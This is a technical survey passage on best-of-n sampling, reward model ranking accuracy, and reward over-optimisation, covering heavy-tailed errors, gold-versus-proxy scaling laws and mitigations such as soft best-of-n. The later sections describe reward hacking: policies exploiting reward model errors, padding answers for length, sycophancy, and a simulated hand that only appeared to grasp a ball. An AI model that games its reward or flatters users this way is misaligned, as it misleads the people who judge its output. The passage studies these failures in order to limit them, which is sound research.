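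### Only the order of the scores counts

Suppose three answers score 0.2, 1.1 and 1.2. The third has the highest score, and multiplying all three scores by a thousand or passing them through the logistic function doesn't change that. Any increasing function $f$ leaves the choice unchanged, because $r(x, y_i) > r(x, y_j)$ implies $f(r(x, y_i)) > f(r(x, y_j))$. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, so it doesn't matter here that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point.

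Reward variance doesn't affect which answer is chosen either. Razin and colleagues made an artificial reward model by shrinking an existing model's scores a thousandfold. Training with it was slow, but it picks the same answers as the original unless rounding makes the computer store two different scores as the same number, creating a tie.

Most of the ranking also has no effect on which answer is chosen. Suppose four of sixteen answers are good. The reward model can rank three of the good ones last without affecting the quality of the choice, as long as it ranks the fourth first. But if it gives a bad answer the highest score, best-of-n selects that answer, however well the reward model ranks the other fifteen. Best-of-n therefore requires accuracy among the highest-scoring candidates, and the relevant range narrows as $n$ grows. The highest-scoring of sixteen answers is on average at the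 94th percentile of the scores that the policy's answers receive, and the highest-scoring of a hundred is at the 99th. Fewer than one in 250 random pairs of answers have both members in the top 6 percent, so ranking accuracy on random pairs is a poor measure of accuracy in this range.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how well reward models pick the best answer from a list. A model passes a list only if it scores the winning answer above every losing one. On helpfulness, GPT-4o, the best model overall, judged 81.5 percent of pairs correctly but passed only 63.9 percent of lists. The average drop across models was similar. Some drop is inevitable because passing a list takes several correct comparisons. If errors were independent, 81.5 percent accuracy on pairs would give 66 percent on lists with two losing answers and 54 percent on lists with three. When Zhou and colleagues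 had reward models pick from five real answers, list scores generally predicted the results better than pair scores.

An all-or-nothing test is stricter than best-of-n requires, though, because confusing two excellent answers does almost no harm compared with returning a poor one. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that comparisons between middling and poor answers were the most informative for best-of-n. It may also help explain how the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, despite its simplicity, reached a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results.

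### The expected gain

How much better is the chosen answer than a single random one? Let $S$ be the score and $Q$ the true quality of an answer to a given prompt, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of quality that the score misses. It is independent of $S$, so choosing the highest $S$ leaves its average at zero. That gives

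$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(S_1, \dots, S_n)].$$

The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws is a known quantity. For $\rho = 0.7$ the gains are:

| Answers sampled | Expected maximum score | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 |

Gains are in standard deviations. A gain of 1.24 lifts the average chosen answer to about the 89th percentile of what the policy writes on that prompt, compared with the 96th for a perfect reward model. A correlation of 0.7, which isn't especially high, corresponds to a ranking accuracy of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$, or about 75 percent, for normal variables.

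Each fourfold increase in $n$, the number of answers sampled, raises the reward by less than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes choosing $n$ as a trade-off between reward and computation.

The normal assumption is least reliable for the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones best-of-n selects. A correlation summarises all the answers, most of which are middling. If quality rose steadily with the score but levelled off in the top tenth, the overall correlation would hardly change, yet going from 16 samples to 64 would barely improve quality. The relation can even reverse, as in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), where accuracy on school mathematics first rises with $n$ and later falls.

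The assumption also fails when answers are either right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, sixteen independent attempts include a correct one with probability $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56 percent. A reward model that selects one of the sixteen can therefore be right at most 56 percent of the time, and a weak one will be right much less often. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes making a correct solution available from selecting it.

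Whether best-of-n makes good use of its samples depends on the measure of success. Earlier analyses found it suboptimal in terms of expected true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use the win rate, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins. They prove that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure, in both samples and computation, under mild conditions on the language model and the reward model. Win rate seems the more natural measure for reward models trained on comparisons. But it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it may suit chat better than tasks where a rare bad answer could do serious harm.

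### From summaries to school mathematics

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly with reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n mostly to compare metrics. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post, picked one using a given metric, and asked people how good the picks were. Picking by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, stopped improving quality with far fewer samples than picking by a learned reward model, and at a lower level of quality.

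They also compared best-of-n with PPO. When the two methods reached the same average reward, people found the summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

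$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.2 for $n = 512$, whereas the final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues had divergences of 14 and 18. The density also shows that best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so it cannot find behaviour that the policy practically never produces.

A year later, best-of-n outperformed reinforcement learning in a direct comparison. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons of answers. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68 percent of the time. They preferred answers from a policy trained with PPO on the same reward model to those of the fine-tuned model 58 percent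 of the time. Combining the two methods brought no significant benefit. Labellers also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

Best-of-n may work especially well with browsing because, as Nakano and colleagues point out, 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model evaluates what they found with hindsight. With a perfect reward model and no noise in the labelling, the best of 64 would beat a fresh answer 64 times in 65, but the actual preference rate was 68 percent. Under the normal model, that rate implies a correlation of only about 0.28 between the reward model's score and one labeller's impression. Disagreement among labellers accounts for part of the shortfall.

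In mathematics, the final answer can replace the labeller. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school problems, a dataset called GSM8K that researchers still use. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on the training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution had reached the right answer, using the loss

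$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(z \log p + (1 - z) \log(1 - p)\big),$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p$ is the predicted probability. Solutions that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. Only the order of the verifier's probabilities affected its choice, so they did not have to be calibrated. This method improved results about as much as using a language model 30 times the size, but it didn't help when the training set was small.

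Cobbe and colleagues found that fine-tuning the generator for longer improved its single best guess, but made its solutions so alike that fewer problems had even one correct solution among 100. They therefore stopped after two passes through the data. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

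Ranking solutions more accurately leads to better choices, at least on this kind of problem. *HSRM* (2026) tests a verifier on solutions from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Increasing the verifier's training set from 25 to 500 problems raised the chance that it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem from 61 to 72 percent. When the verifier chose the best of eight solutions, accuracy rose from 83.4 to 86.2 percent.

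### Voting and tournaments

Majority voting needs no reward model. The developer samples $n$ solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. This works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it can't be used for summaries.

Voting and best-of-n fail in different situations. Suppose 20 percent of a model's solutions reach the correct answer and 40 percent reach the same wrong answer. Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer, while a good verifier can still pick a correct solution. A wrong solution that the verifier scores highly, but that appears only once in a thousand samples, will never win a vote but may well win a best-of-1,000 selection. Cobbe and colleagues combined the methods by letting only the verifier's top-ranked solutions vote. If six of the top ten are correct, the vote succeeds even when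 the highest-scoring solution is wrong.

A pairwise judge gives no scores to sort by, so it needs a tournament. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes PairJudge RM, which uses knockout rounds. Sixteen answers require 15 comparisons, and the best answer has to win four in a row. If the judge gets each of those right 80 percent of the time, the best answer wins the tournament with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent. When the best answer is eliminated, the winner is often nearly as good. Zhong and colleagues describe comparing every pair of answers instead, which makes one wrong verdict less harmful. For sixteen answers, this takes 120 comparisons, while a scalar reward model needs 16 scorings.

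### Reward models that write before they score

A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. A generative reward model writes out a judgement, and a second sample may contain a relevant point that the first did not.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model reads a question with all its candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, then writes a critique and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. This procedure can be run many times, with the answers in a new random order each time, and each answer's final score is the sum of its scores. Summing can also break ties, since two answers that both get 8 in one critique may have totals of 32 and 30 after four.

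Its training targets the property that best-of-n needs. After an initial round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek-GRM learned by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the answer known to be best received the strictly highest score, and −1 otherwise. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to predict which critiques had picked the right answer, so that only the more promising half counted towards the sum. They compared these methods with others built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, averaging accuracy over several reward model benchmarks:

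| Method | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, all critiques | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, better half of critiques | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Ordinary language-model judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Written critique, then a scalar score | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

Comparing many summed judgements with a single random one exaggerates the gain from sampling, because random sampling makes a single judgement worse. DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9 with one judgement when it always wrote its most likely next word. Summing 32 randomly sampled judgements raised that score by only 1.1 points, and discarding the weaker critiques helped more.

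The average also obscures a difference on the benchmark of questions with checkable answers, where a Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model scored 66.7 and the strongest version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2. The older Bradley-Terry design may therefore still be better at choosing among solutions to a mathematics problem, with less computation. Other evidence on the two designs is mixed. Several general-purpose language models ranked near the top of the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, but generative models lost more accuracy than scalar ones when judging lists of answers instead of pairs.

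### When training is cheaper

Best-of-n requires generating and scoring $n$ answers for every query. Scoring usually takes less computation than generation, because a scalar reward model reads an answer in one pass while the language model writes it one token at a time. Scoring takes a larger share when a judge writes 32 critiques. Developers can save some of the computation used for generation by stopping unpromising answers early, as Speculative Rejection does.

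Reinforcement learning costs a lot once and nothing extra per query. Let $g$ be the cost of generating an answer, $s$ the cost of scoring it and $T$ the cost of training the policy. Best-of-n costs $Qn(g+s)$ for $Q$ queries, and the trained policy costs $T + Qg$. Training becomes cheaper beyond

$$Q^* = \frac{T}{n(g+s) - g}.$$

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need a reward model, so the compute used to train it doesn't affect the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for their larger model. If generating a summary took one second on a GPU and scoring it took a tenth of a second, best-of-16 would use an extra 16.6 seconds of GPU time per summary, and would match the compute spent on reinforcement learning after about 1.7 million summaries. For 100,000 summaries, best-of-16 would add only 19 GPU-days.

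The formula is based on the assumption that best-of-n and a trained policy work equally well, but best-of-n did better in the *WebGPT* results, and a trained policy may do better on other tasks. Best-of-n also lets a developer replace the reward model quickly, whereas a trained policy would need another training run. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) mentions several methods that offer a compromise for heavily used services. They train a policy to imitate the output of best-of-n, so that each answer needs only one sample.

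## How far a reward model can be optimised before it misleads

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both look for answers with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search finds more of both kinds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins it, and that estimate is usually too high.

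### Why the largest errors matter most

Write an answer's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}.$$

When quality and error vary equally, answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2. The score is higher than the quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so searching harder keeps improving quality.

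The outcome changes if a few answers have errors far larger than any real difference in quality. The quirk described earlier, which scores one answer in a thousand above all others whatever its quality, produces such errors. A reward model that has this quirk but scores everything else perfectly ranks 99.9 percent of random pairs correctly. The table compares it with the earlier model with normally distributed errors, which ranks only 75 percent of pairs correctly.

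| Answers sampled | Quality gain with rare, huge errors | Quality gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 2.70 |

Gains are in standard deviations of quality. The more accurate model works best with between 100 and 200 samples. With 10,000, the gain disappears.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about selecting answers with an imperfect reward model. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent of quality and a developer accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted answers returns to its starting level as the threshold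 rises. If the tail of the errors is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

A KL penalty does not stop a policy from exploiting the reward model, because the policy can exploit huge errors while changing very little. Let $q$ be the probability that the starting policy produces an answer that the reward model overrates by more than $t$. Raising this probability to $\alpha$ adds roughly $\alpha t$ to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about $\alpha \log(\alpha / q)$. To gain 10 points, the policy needs $\alpha = 10/t$. If the errors have a heavy tail, such as $q = 1/t^2$, the KL divergence is 0.09 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.001 for $t = 100{,}000$. At $t = 100{,}000$, the policy behaves as before 99.99 percent of the time, so its true quality barely changes. If the tail is thin, with $q = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence stays close to 10 for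 both values of $t$.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones. Producing the best of them 1 percent of the time would add about 0.03 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest thin tails, although they describe the models' scores rather than the errors in those scores.

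Thin-tailed errors guarantee improvement only when they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. A reward model trained on ordinary answers may consistently overrate or consistently underrate unusual ones.

### Gold scores and distance from the start

Measuring the decline directly would require human judgements at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

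The gold score first rose and then fell. These curves fitted the results for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score relative to the starting policy's, and $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain, and $\beta$ describes the loss that eventually exceeds it. Both depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

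For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't describe the start of training.

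For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from the formula derived earlier, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. For 16 samples it gives 1.84, so $d$ is about 1.35. They chose the shape of the best-of-n curve using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that its prediction held for $n$ up to 60,000. That is 60 times as many samples, but $d$ grows only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The formula is exact only if answers never tie or repeat. Otherwise it is an upper bound on the divergence, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for 16 samples and grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the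 probability of the policy's most likely answer. For $n = 16$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers and modest $n$, but poor for one-word answers.

### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed almost constant across proxy sizes while $\beta$ fell, so larger proxies mainly delayed the decline and made it less steep. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

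The larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it performed better at the start, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Because only two policy sizes were compared, this is weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

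With best-of-n, the gold score peaked and then declined at a much smaller KL divergence than with reinforcement learning, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Direct preference optimisation and related methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the policy's quality still rises and then falls as optimisation continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The curve fits well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, has a similar error. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact formula.

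Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain of any policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

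where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt, and the data say nothing about the rest. If $p$ is one in a thousand and $M$ is 300,000, the logarithm is 6.4, so a KL budget above 6.4 cannot raise the limit further.

In this model, the ideal reward model scores each answer by its expected quality given the data, and an answer the data provide no information about gets an average score. Optimising for this score can never lower expected quality, so the gain levels off without falling. Quality declines in real experiments because the reward models give high scores to answers unlike any in their training data.

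Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The experiments show that returns diminish steeply, but they don't establish the exact relationship. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold raises it by only 40 percent.

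### When more samples make best-of-n worse

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary answers. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and their average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the average error is at most 0.2 with 16 samples. With 400 samples the limit is 1, which is the full width of the scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

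Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to bound how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy. Apart from constants and for quality between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ measures how rare good answers are. If the better policy simply picks at random from the best 5 percent of answers, $C$ is 20. The first term falls as more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them, and the second rises as the selection exploits more errors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with $\sqrt{n}$. In the worst case, even the ideal $n$ leaves a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves order $\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01. A developer rarely knows the ideal $n$, which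 can also differ from prompt to prompt.

Under the heading "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem that, as the number of samples $n$ grows, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Steady improvement is one of these possibilities, so the theorem does not show that over-optimisation is inevitable. It is also too general as stated, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that the only good answers are those that score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.999th. Best-of-$n$ then returns a good answer 49 percent of the time with one sample, 90 percent with 10, 1 percent with 1,000 and almost always with a million, so average quality changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it.

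The simplest defence is to choose $n$ carefully. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of answers with both reward model scores and true quality scores to calculate the $n$ at which average quality stops rising. The true scores can come from a stronger but more expensive judge. Because HedgeTune searches for a turning point, it is worth checking its result against a few other values of $n$.

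Soft best-of-n keeps $n$ fixed but picks answer $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{s r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's score and $s$ sets how strongly the method favours high scores. For scores of 0.2, 1.1 and 1.2 and $s = 5$, the probabilities are 0.4, 38 and 62 percent. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after altering the scores so that quality fell as the score rose among the top 5 percent. With a well-chosen $s$, soft best-of-n achieved about 10 percent higher quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. In a more realistic test with small trained proxies, it reached peak quality without the later decline. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, the best setting was $s = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

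Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule that limits how much more likely any answer can become. The rule draws $n$ answers and finds a cut-off $c$ at which the weights $w_i = \max\{0, (r_i - c)/\eta\}$ average 1, where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and $\eta = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.55 and the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 3.5, so the top answer is about seven times as likely to be accepted as the second-best.

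The weight is the factor by which the rule raises an answer's probability. If the reward model's score is bounded, the weight has a maximum that doesn't grow with $n$. If that maximum is 30, a quirk that occurs in one answer in a thousand appears in at most 3 percent of the returned answers, even with a million samples.

Huang and colleagues compared this rule with best-of-n using 8,192 samples per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on school mathematics relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

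| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The rule prevented harm from the weakest reward model but brought no clear gain with the better ones. The comparison also favours the rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\eta$ but left $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* also describes the improvement as limited, and suggests that best-of-n already stays close to the original policy unless $n$ grows exponentially.

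Ordinary best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but soft and pessimistic selection also depend on the scores' scale. Shrinking all scores a thousandfold would make either rule choose almost at random unless the developer adjusted $s$ or $\eta$ to match. HedgeTune avoids this by converting scores to percentiles first.

### Features that policies exploit

The clearest example in language is length, which Gao and colleagues explain a reward model can come to overvalue. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, including at lengths it has never seen. Length may also accompany quality without causing it, since informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. They mention that optimised policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short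 ones, but they give no figures.

Because length is easy to measure, a developer can subtract its effect from the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests such a correction. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models trained with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length.

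Style can also mislead a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer answers from models in their own family, which may be an example of this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness and sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, as common shortcuts.

Sycophancy may come from the labels. If annotators prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward agreement. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't correct this. Experiments with a gold model can't detect it, because they treat the gold model's labels as correct. Similar failures occur in robot control. One simulated hand only appeared to grasp a ball, and one robot received full reward for picking up the wrong object.

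### Limiting over-optimisation during training

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. When they varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They caution that other training settings may change this result. A developer who uses a penalty still has to find out how far the policy can safely move.

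Early stopping needs evidence from outside the reward model, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of answers has begun to fall. The developer can have people or a stronger judge compare answers from successive checkpoints and keep the best checkpoint. This method is only as accurate as those comparisons. If the judge shares the reward model's bias towards long answers, for example, the developer will stop training too late.

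An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score any of them gives. If three models each independently overrate a random 1 percent of answers, all three will overrate the same answer only about once in a million. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same mistakes, and adding more models does not correct an error they all share. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites work from 2023 that found ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

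Fresh labels address the cause more directly. The developer pauses training, collects comparisons of the current policy's answers and trains a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their fitted curve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Adding up the gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k).$$

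The improvement of $k$ stages over a single stage is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. A second stage adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$, while a tenth adds only $0.11\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$. These diminishing gains were calculated, not measured in an experiment, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents them as a finding. The calculation assumes that each new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the last and that the distances add up. It must also fail for very large $k$, because each stage would be too short for the fitted curve to apply.

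## Filtering and labelling training data for language models

In best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, a reward model's scores guide a search, and a longer search finds more of the reward model's errors. A developer can instead score a dataset once before training, then fine-tune the language model on the filtered or labelled data.

Developers use reward model scores to select or label training data in three ways. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several answers to each prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring ones. In filtering, the developer scores existing examples and removes the low-scoring ones. In pair labelling, the developer labels the higher-scoring of two answers as preferred and the other as rejected, then trains the policy on the pairs, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

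### Best per prompt or best overall

*Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, notes that the method is very common but that published accounts leave out most of the practical details. The developer picks prompts, often from an earlier fine-tuning stage, samples several answers to each and scores them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, using the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning.

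There are two ways to select. Suppose a developer has four answers to each of three prompts and wants to keep three answers in total:

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a simple sum | **2.9** | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Write a short poem | 0.4 | **1.5** | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Fix a difficult bug | −1.1 | −0.6 | **0.3** | −1.4 |

Keeping the best answer to each prompt selects the three in bold, while keeping the best three overall selects only answers to the sum.

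The overall selection also depends on how high each prompt's scores are as a group, which training on comparisons does not determine. For example, subtracting 2.2 from every score for the sum would change the best three overall to two poems and one answer to the sum.

Filtering by score would favour easy prompts even if scores were perfectly comparable across prompts, because the answers to easy prompts are better. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows this on a counting task. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 prompts and kept every answer that a programmed checker marked correct. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 but produced only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept.

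Selecting the best answer to each prompt avoids this imbalance, but it keeps an answer even when all of them are bad. For example, the third answer to the bug may not fix it. A developer can also set a minimum score, but this again requires scores that are comparable across prompts.

As a control for either method, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers. If this copy does as well as the first, either the reward model or the set of sampled answers provides no useful signal.

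### Removing poor examples

Many datasets have only one answer per prompt, so a filter has to apply the same cut-off to every prompt. For the model in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA removed synthetic dialogues that scored below a fixed threshold. Its reward model predicts human ratings of five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, so the threshold has a clearer meaning than it would for a model trained on comparisons. But when NVIDIA scored another language model's answers, the average helpfulness score was higher for synthetic prompts than for real users' prompts. NVIDIA attributes this to the real prompts being harder. A strict threshold would therefore tend to remove the examples closest to actual use.

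A language model can rate training data on a fixed scale without being trained for the task. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models whose fine-tuning data was filtered this way. An open model called gpt-oss-120b rated each example from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only examples that scored 5 on every scale. Of the answers written with high reasoning effort to prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, 91 percent passed this filter and two others. Because so many of these answers got top marks, the ratings could be used to remove poor answers but not to identify the best ones. gpt-oss-120b had also written these answers, which may have made its ratings more generous.

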